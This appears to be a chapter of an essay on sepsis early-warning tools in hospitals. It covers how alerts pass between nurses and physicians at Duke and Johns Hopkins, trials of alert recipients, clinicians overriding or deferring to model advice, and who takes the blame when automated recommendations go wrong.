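Existing audits have gaps of this kind. Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which it did much worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. They did not report results by disability, language or gender identity. In Dutta and colleagues' data, race was unknown for 13.9% of visits, and those visits included 572 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases. Their smallest racial category combined multiracial, American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific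 Islander patients and had only 10 cases under SEP-1. A model could fail badly for one of those groups without the combined figure showing it.

Leaving a characteristic out of the record is different from leaving it out of a model. The care-management model did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could show the model's effect on Black patients only because the hospital had recorded race separately. If hospitals stopped recording race in response to the health department's 2026 pledge not to "sort people by race", the same model could produce the same disparity, and no one could repeat the analysis that revealed it.

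## Sepsis alerts between nurses and physicians

A sepsis alert often reaches a nurse first, but a nurse usually cannot order the antibiotics and has to get someone with more authority to act. This problem is much older than machine learning. In 1967 the American psychiatrist Leonard Stein described a "doctor-nurse game", in which the nurse recommends a treatment without seeming to, and the doctor asks for the recommendation without seeming to ask. In one of his examples, a nurse phones a doctor at night about a patient who can't sleep. The doctor asks what has helped before, the nurse names a drug and a dose, and the doctor orders it, which keeps the doctor's authority intact even though the nurse has in effect chosen the drug.

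Nurses have gained training and formal responsibility since then, but the hierarchy remains. *Against Hierarchy* (Essex, 2026) cites recent research in which rank still affected who could speak and whose concerns colleagues took seriously. Other interviews linked hierarchy to burnout and to staff feeling less able to speak up for patients. The essay argues for much flatter organisations and does not try to weigh the benefits of a chain of command, so it is more useful for identifying the harms of hierarchy than for judging whether they outweigh the benefits. It also distinguishes the authority to direct what people do from the authority to direct what they believe. An alert could give a nurse's concerns more credibility without giving the nurse any authority to direct colleagues' actions.

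Nurses or nurse technicians did the manual screening in 16 of the 17 studies reviewed in *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*. In every study, whoever found a positive result had to notify a physician or another clinician, such as a nurse practitioner or the nurse in charge. Nurses could start tests themselves in only two studies.

### From the model to the telephone

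Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried a simpler warning system, and staff had largely ignored it. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that a pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Elish (2018) reports a lower figure for the earlier system in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, with nurses dismissing 63.4% of alerts.

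In 2016 a group of Duke physicians proposed a new attempt, which became Sepsis Watch. Clinicians there believed that most failures happened after someone recognised sepsis, when staff lost track of the many steps in SEP-1, the treatment checklist on which Medicare grades hospitals. Most of the software therefore tracks a patient's treatment. Another part predicts sepsis, using a model that the team developed on about 42,000 hospital stays at Duke.

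Every hour, the model estimates how likely each adult in the emergency department is to meet the hospital's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. The software also checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets them. An iPad app shows each patient as a coloured card, which is black if the patient meets the criteria, red if the risk score is above 60%, orange for medium risk and yellow for low risk.

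A rapid response nurse, who specializes in patients who are getting worse, watches the iPad from another part of the hospital. The original instructions told the nurse to phone the emergency department's attending physician, who does not see the app, about every red or black card. If the attending says the patient doesn't need treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a page for screened patients. If the attending agrees the patient needs treatment, the nurse moves the card to a treatment page and checks that the staff complete each step. The nurse may not move a card to either page before speaking with the attending, and may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

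The designers chose a human caller because of the earlier pop-ups. Physicians said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. A nurse would receive the alerts and pass them on in a form physicians would listen to. This reduced alarm fatigue among physicians, largely by giving the alarms to nurses. One emergency physician compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers information and calls it out to the right people.

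### Ten calls for two patients

At the 60% threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, meaning that one in five red cards was correct. If the scores had matched the actual chance of sepsis, at least six in ten would have been correct. The nurses were wise to tell physicians the risk category and not the number, since an attending who heard "60%" would have overestimated the risk threefold.

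Of every ten calls a nurse makes about red cards, on average two would concern patients who had or would develop sepsis and eight would be false alarms. If the calls are independent, the chance that a new nurse's first five calls all interrupt senior doctors with false alarms is about 33% (0.8⁵), and the chance that the first ten all do is about 11%. Black cards should be correct more often, but they concern patients whose illness the physician is more likely to have noticed.

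The two correct calls are useful only if the attending has not already thought of sepsis. One emergency physician told interviewers that Sepsis Watch calls reliably came about an hour after the physician had ordered blood cultures. Kamran and colleagues measured this problem, called label leakage, in another sepsis model, where the score rises because a physician already suspects sepsis. If the attending has already acted on one of the two true cases, only one of the nurse's ten calls provides useful new information.

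Suppose the nurse spends eight minutes reading each patient's chart and two minutes on the phone. Ten calls take 100 minutes of the nurse's time and 20 minutes of the attending's, in ten interruptions. If the alerts went straight to the attending, who then read the charts, the physician would take on the 80 minutes of reading. These times are invented, but the design does shift work from the physician to the nurse. This may be a sensible use of staff, since an emergency physician's time is scarce and a patient whose sepsis the nurse helps catch gains a great deal from 50 minutes of reading and talking.

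### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, studied Sepsis Watch before and during its introduction and, with Elizabeth Anne Watkins, wrote the main account of the fieldwork. The research included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation at the hospital. Usually a physician raises the diagnosis and a nurse carries out the treatment. Sepsis Watch reversed this, because a nurse who had never seen the patient phoned a senior doctor, often a stranger, to ask about a diagnosis the doctor had not made.

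Elish and Watkins argue that a new tool breaks things in a workplace, such as expectations about who tells whom what, and that somebody has to do "repair work" before the tool can work. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published their report, the rapid response nurses did most of this work, and it was often hidden and undervalued. It included emotional labour, managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job.

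For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses. Some grouped patients by area of the department so that one call to a physician covered several. They avoided calling just before a change of shift, and some asked how the physician was, to judge how busy the department was. Many said that a call had to be short, direct and polite.

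The nurses also read the patient's chart before phoning, which the designers had not asked them to do. One nurse described mentioning the patient's cough and the tests already ordered, to show that this was not a "cold call", and then asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" Much as in Stein's game, the nurse presents the diagnosis as something the doctor may already have in mind. The nurse can also attribute the suggestion to the app, because the patient has "popped up at high risk", whereas a nurse who is worried about a patient without an alert cannot.

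But the cover fails when the physician asks for a reason. The model doesn't explain its scores, and physicians sometimes asked nurses why it had flagged a patient who looked well. One nurse said all they had was the colour the computer had assigned. Nurses coped by waiting for more information to appear in the record before they called. Sandhu and colleagues point out that this delays the warning, although the model predicts well within the first hour of a patient's arrival. A nurse who needs a better case to persuade a senior colleague therefore loses some of the time the prediction was meant to save.

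Nurses normally assess patients in person, but these nurses became expert at judging sepsis from a distance by putting together laboratory results, notes and trends. Sendak and colleagues credit this expertise with making the tool usable. They developed the tool, and Elish co-wrote their paper, so the account comes from people with a stake in the project, though Elish's research had independent funding.

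### What the two professions thought of the calls

Sandhu and colleagues also interviewed seven emergency physicians. All the interviews took place between January and April 2019, beginning four months after launch. The nurses generally trusted the model and believed that it had improved care, but the physicians were less positive. One knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call, and said that many of the false alarms were for people with lung disease. Another described every phone call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Physicians also complained that the nurse phoned only the attending, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on.

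Several things besides the tool's quality could explain the difference. The implementation team gave the nurses data on the programme's success, while several physicians were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians. Physicians at a large teaching hospital already considered themselves good at spotting sepsis, and thought the tool would help trainees or smaller hospitals more.

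The calls still changed how physicians behaved, and in a small way attendings now had to anticipate nurses' opinions. One physician described imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and about to call, and thought this had made the department more vigilant. Physicians who distrusted a prediction reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. Early on, nurses heard physicians worry that they could be sued for malpractice if they declined to treat after a call and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

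The nurses did not use this position to argue with the doctors. "They are the physician", one nurse said, adding that the doctors could see the patient while the nurse had only a computer screen. Deferring for this reason is reasonable, since a physical examination can reveal things that are missing from the record. But it also meant that the model's warning went no further once the attending said no.

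After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. This spared physicians some interruptions and let nurses use their judgement about when to phone. Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the trial registration, describes a planned second phase that would let the rapid response team place orders for suitable patients under an agreed protocol. The first phase had left orders to the patient's own physicians, so this change would have given the nurse authority as well as information.

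The registration lists 32,003 patients, all under Sepsis Watch, with no comparison group, so even a fall in deaths would be hard to attribute to the tool. Sendak and colleagues report that an evaluation of the workflow found better compliance with the sepsis treatment checklist, but they give no death rates, and neither do Sandhu and colleagues. The team had aimed to manage sepsis better, "not necessarily to decrease mortality", as Elish put it before the launch. Compliance with the checklist is only weakly linked to survival, so the improvement is little evidence of whether patients lived longer.

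### A sepsis tool without a caller

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, places the alert in the patient's electronic record, on a page that both nurses and physicians can see, instead of relying on a phone call. Nurses have a section for their assessment. Physicians and other prescribers confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they know more, and only they can place orders.

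| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert | A rapid response nurse outside the department | The patient's own nurses and physicians |
| How the physician learns of it | A phone call | The patient's record |
| Who settles it | The attending, by phone | A prescriber, on the alert page |
| When it appears | Up to four hours before the patient meets the criteria | After a sign that an organ is failing |
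| Share correct | 20% of patients scored above 60% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |

The figures in the last row measure different things. Duke checked its scores against a definition of sepsis, while the TREWS figure is the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed, and seeing an alert may make clinicians more inclined to agree with it. The TREWS figures come from five hospitals, where clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, 53% within an hour.

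*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. Nurses and physicians both described the tool as a partner and a "second pair of eyes", and in the emergency department both used it to decide whom to see first. One nurse said staff tried to get flagged patients to a physician sooner and to start some of the work at triage. Physicians felt the final decision was still theirs, and did not mind that they could not follow the model's reasoning.

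Part of this goodwill probably comes from the fact that TREWS waits for a sign of organ failure before alerting. The developers added this delay because clinicians and the hospital's quality team wanted something they could verify at the bedside. It gave up some early warning so that staff would not have to defend a prediction about a patient who still looked well, as nurses at Duke had to. The hospital using TREWS had also just switched off an older alert that kept prompting physicians to repeat a test, and almost any replacement would have compared well with it.

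The interviewers asked mainly about how people worked with the software, for example how TREWS had changed a clinician's practice, so a nurse who had struggled to get a physician to respond to an alert might not have mentioned it. The study therefore cannot show that a shared screen removes the hierarchy. Its authors include people from Johns Hopkins and from a company, Bayesian Health. Like those at Duke, its physicians worried that an alert could commit them to treatment. They were concerned that regulators might use such tools to standardise care against a clinician's judgement.

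*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a later study that followed TREWS across five hospitals and 590,736 patients. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert identified before anyone gave antibiotics, the study reported lower mortality when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly. The study did not randomise these patients, and clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases fastest. Rhee, Train and colleagues found that patients with unclear symptoms did worse for reasons that had little to do with speed.

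### Trials of who receives the alert

A 2019 review, *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis*, listed which team members to alert as an unanswered research question. Hospitals had to choose anyway, sometimes for practical reasons. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes an emergency department system whose developers thought that bedside nurses should get its messages. But they sent the messages only to the doctors and other clinicians responsible for orders, because the nurses didn't carry pagers.

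Many clinicians think that the alert should go to whoever can order treatment. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 6 bedside nurses and 9 prescribers about an imagined sepsis tool. One view was that an alert would be less useful to nurses, who do not place orders. The argument for alerting nurses is that they are usually nearer to the patient, see the alert sooner and can start the tests.

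Two trials in New York, both called SEPTIC, tested these ideas directly. One covered 12,284 hospital inpatients, according to Syfrah (2023), a trial database. The other, in Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, enrolled 25,668. Both used a simple rule based on signs of inflammation instead of machine learning. When a patient met the rule, a computer randomly assigned them to no alert or to an alert sent to the nurse, the prescriber, or both. For the inpatients, the main outcome was whether staff took blood cultures, measured lactate and gave new antibiotics within three hours.

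The fourth group lets the researchers see whether the two alerts help or duplicate each other. Suppose these shares of patients received all three steps in time.

| | Prescriber not alerted | Prescriber alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse not alerted | 20% | 26% |
| Nurse alerted | 24% | 27% |

In this invented example, alerting the nurse adds 4 percentage points when the prescriber gets no alert, but only 1 point when the prescriber gets one. The interaction is the difference, 1 − 4 = −3, and its negative sign means that the alerts partly replace each other. A hospital with these results would do better to alert only the prescriber and spare the nurses. If the figure with both alerts were 35% instead of 27%, the nurse's alert would add 9 points on top of the prescriber's, the interaction would be +5, and the hospital would have a reason to alert both. The two trials have finished, but their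 registrations give no results.

The other trials mostly compare an alert with no alert, so they say less about the recipient.

- *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pages sent when a patient was at risk of missing a step in the three-hour checklist. With the pages, staff ordered and delivered the care that guidelines recommend significantly more often. The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths, and physicians often stopped the antibiotics early because infection had become doubtful.
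- A trial that ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Severe Sepsis Early Warning Alert* describes sent a pop-up to the next nurse or physician who opened the chart. It also paged a crisis nurse, who assessed the patient and notified both. Sendak and colleagues count that alert among the attempts that failed.
- *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out the design of a much larger trial, in which the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician each had to acknowledge it. Forty-five wards at five hospitals switched to the alerts in a random order. The 29,442 patients in the screening group had lower 90-day mortality in hospital than the 30,613 without screening, as HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports.

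The large trial is the best evidence that an alert can save lives, and in it both nurses and physicians acknowledged the alert. But the wards without screening had neither the alert nor the double acknowledgement, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

Two studies in the 2026 review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* suggest that requiring staff to act on an alert matters more than displaying it. In the first, showing staff a septic shock alert barely changed the share of patients who received the main treatment, which was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it. In the second, the nurse and physician had to meet and discuss any patient with a high score on Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient is getting worse. The researchers compared otherwise similar patients just above and just below the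 score threshold. The required discussion was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated.

That result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the two studies concerned different illnesses. Still, a compulsory meeting removes the step that the Duke nurses found hardest, because neither person has to justify raising the subject.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same score to call the rapid response team automatically. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths in hospital fell by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the team was also called more often. Nurses may avoid calling the team for fear of looking foolish, and with automatic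 calls a junior nurse no longer has to decide whether a worry justifies one. But the nurse and the physician also lose the chance to decide that the patient doesn't need the team. The study found an association, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the fall in deaths.

An alert can also go to a pharmacist, who can prepare the antibiotics without settling any question of rank between nurse and physician. In a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the hospital combined a flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with this system, compared with 3.0 hours without it, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

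*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians comply with the required process. Nurses could plausibly raise compliance by drawing blood early or mentioning the alert in person, which makes the physician's order easier to place, or lower it by dismissing the alert, which removes a reminder. The effect is hard to isolate because nurses tend to respond quickly to patients who look very ill, and physicians treat those patients quickly whatever the nurse does. If the link holds up, the compliance scores hospitals use to judge physicians partly measure nurses' work.

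### More say, or more work

Most of the evidence that sepsis tools empower nurses comes from the accounts of rapid response nurses at Duke. They took pride in the role and enjoyed the detective work. One welcomed "a totally new job title" and thought a nurse with good judgement made a useful second check. Two of these nurses had helped design the system, and front-line complaints led to changes in it. Nurses who had known few emergency physicians now had a regular reason to speak to the most senior ones, and relations improved over time.

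The claim that the tools add unpaid work is somewhat too broad, because the rapid response nurses watched the iPad during their ordinary shifts and the hospital was paying for those hours. But the skill in their calls went unrecognised, although the tool could not work without it. The plan had not included it. The nurses at Duke seem to have both gained standing and taken on more work. The strongest sign that the nurses valued the work is that some preferred it. One would rather watch the app than spend the time "doing turns, pulling up, boosting, cleaning".

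The gains at Duke went to a small specialist team, while bedside nurses in the emergency department had to take the blood samples, give the infusions and meet the deadlines that followed a confirmed alert. Sandhu and colleagues did not interview any of these nurses. Bedside nurses elsewhere have shown little interest in extra tasks attached to alerts. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* reports a randomised trial that offered nurses a short lesson through a sepsis alert in the patient record. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lesson was viewed only 30 times, and patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

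Some hospitals give nurses authority along with the alert. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* (2026) describes a team that a nurse coordinates. When an alert sounds, the nurse assesses the patient within 5 minutes and calls the others, including emergency physicians and intensive care consultants, who must reach the bedside within 15 minutes. Unlike the Sepsis Watch nurse, this nurse has the right to summon senior colleagues. In return, the nurse must first pass a two-week course with written and practical tests, and must record when each alert arrived, when the assessment ended and when the physician was told, which makes a late entry easy to trace to the nurse.

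Researchers at Columbia University took a different approach and built nurses' judgement into the score itself. Their early warning system, CONCERN, estimates a patient's risk every hour from patterns in how nurses watch and document the patient. Nurses check on a patient more often when they are worried, so these patterns capture some of the unease that most records have no field for. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the study, says the system makes "nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team" and credits it with faster treatment and lives saved. The researchers tested it in a trial that randomised groups of patients, which is stronger evidence than Duke has for Sepsis Watch.

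A physician who looks at the CONCERN score is in effect consulting the nurse, without the nurse having to phone. But the score reflects the nurse's worry only if the nurse has time to make the extra checks and record them. On a short-staffed night, a worried nurse may leave the same sparse record as a nurse with no worries.

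## Overriding a model: discretion, blame and skill

The nurses at Duke had to persuade physicians to act on an alert. Nurses who think an alert is wrong need a way to avoid acting on it. Hospitals usually say that staff keep their discretion to depart from a rule or recommendation, but two nurses' accounts suggest that this discretion can be hard to use.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said that nurses had to follow the protocol for a flagged patient unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew a blood sample, at some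 cost to the patient and some risk of infection, and the test was negative.

UC Davis described the rules differently, saying it recommends a blood draw after a sepsis alert but does not require one. It said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. The two accounts conflict over whether Beebe could refuse, but in both, refusing involved a physician, whereas she could draw the blood without anyone's permission.

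Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

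Both stories come from the nurses, and a nurse who overrode an alert and was wrong is unlikely to tell a reporter. Hart's refusal also depended on luck, since a physician who could order a different treatment was within earshot.

### From alert to order

An alert starts to work like an order when a hospital attaches a protocol that lists tests and treatments with a time limit for each. Medicare's all-or-nothing SEP-1 checklist encourages hospitals to do this. A nurse may then have to choose between complying and objecting before anyone with the authority to prescribe has seen the patient.

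National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed a physician's or supervisor's permission, and 31% said they were not allowed to. The union has an interest in the result, and nurses' understanding of the rules may differ from the written policy. But nurses who believe they are forbidden to override an algorithm are unlikely to try.

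Staff may also be free to reject an alert's conclusion but still have to evaluate the alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet bedside staff had to evaluate every one. Kaiser said decisions remain with care teams.

Complying with a model is usually quicker than objecting, so time pressure could encourage compliance, but the evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, but they were not treating patients. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which AI advice led participants into errors they would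 probably not have made alone in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. There were few such errors, so the experiment could have missed an effect on frequency.

Staff also find it hard to argue with an alert that gives no reason. UC Davis tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, on Beebe's unit. She said its alerts flagged changes without specifics, and that nurses caught problems in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Management could judge the tool on a year of results, but a nurse has to decide whether to dismiss each alert, knowing that it might be right about that patient.

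### Following wrong advice

Hospitals often rely on staff to catch a model's errors. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Recent randomised trials have tested this by planting errors in the AI's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given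 error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

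Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some may have thought harder about the doubtful cases, while others may have just followed the ratings, which came from three other AI models.

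Another approach is to hide the predictions a model is least sure of. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study of clinicians in which this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more diagnoses.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

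These studies planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases, many more than a good tool should make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI model, gives a better idea of the risk when errors are rare. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%, and readers adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12. If those 12 all came from the 120, about one wrong prediction in ten misled the reader. Overall, the model multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about two and a half.

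Some of this deference has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Clinicians are therefore more likely to defer to an alert that opens the consultation, as Hart's did.

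Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a program classified physicians' notes by whether the physician had the chatbot's help. It did little better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

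### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

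*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in two versions of an OpenAI model, one that used tools and left steps physicians could check, and one that reasoned without tools. Over-reliance, meaning trust in a wrong answer, was 23.9% with the checkable version and 27.4% with the other. Aversion, meaning distrust of a correct answer, was 4.6% with the checkable version and 52.9% with the other. The aversion figures rest on only 5 and 37 cases, but the results suggest that checkable steps mainly help physicians accept good advice and do much less to help them spot bad advice.

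Whether a right to override helps patients depends on how often clinicians make each mistake. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. Clinicians reject its correct advice at rate r and accept its wrong advice at rate w, and anyone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer. Then

final accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Overriding raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × (1 − w) is greater than a × r, where a is the model's accuracy, w is the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept, and r is the share of correct advice that they reject. The table assumes that w is 50% and r is 10%.

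| Model alone | With clinicians free to override | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| 97% | 88.8% | −8.2 points |

According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA similarly argues that physician oversight may make care worse, because where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also tends to outperform people working with AI. Models have improved a great deal since the 2024 trial, which makes the lower rows of the table more relevant.

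The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but flooding a dialysis patient's lungs is much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes that clinicians and the model have the same information. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the care-management study, told Scientific American that models lack much of what staff can see, such as how patients answer questions or walk. An override is easiest to justify when it is based on something the model did not have, like the catheter Hart saw. Clinicians who override because they interpret the same data differently have a weaker case, at least when the model has a good record on that task.

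### The nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people who work with automated systems can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over it. They protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and much of the blame fell on them.

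Clinicians expect to be held responsible when AI contributes to patient harm. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, held focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul. One nurse said that if staff followed an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm, "the fault is ours. We cannot blame AI." In Germany, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses about AI systems that carry out tasks themselves. The interviewees expected to remain responsible for the tasks they handed over. One nurse said that a harmed patient would come to the staff, not the AI.

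Experiments with mock jurors suggest that they are partly right about physicians. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same while the information about AI varied. The results for one of the two cases, a missed brain bleed, were as follows.

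| What jurors learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who misses a bleed is in much more legal danger if the AI found it than if the AI missed it too. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

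The radiologist's workflow also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Reading the scan first may improve the decision as well as the legal defence, given the Columbia finding about order. It also takes longer, which a hospital that bought the tool to speed up reading may not want.

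HealthExec reports that, in an earlier experiment with about 2,000 adults, participants considered a physician less liable for harm to a patient if the physician had followed an AI's advice to give standard care. Rejecting an AI's unusual advice and giving standard care did not lower perceived liability.

Mock jurors in the experiments read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments also covered physicians but not nurses, who may worry more about their employer than about a court.

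Fear of blame can change care without any lawsuit. The invented ward's 5% threshold fits the formula C / (C + B) if a false alert does 1 unit of harm (C) and a caught case brings 19 units of benefit (B). Now let D be the cost to the nurse of taking the blame for a missed case. The nurse will act at

C / (C + B + D)

If D is 30, the threshold falls to 1/50, or 2%. A patient whose risk the nurse estimates at 3% then gets a blood test that isn't worth doing for the patient's sake.

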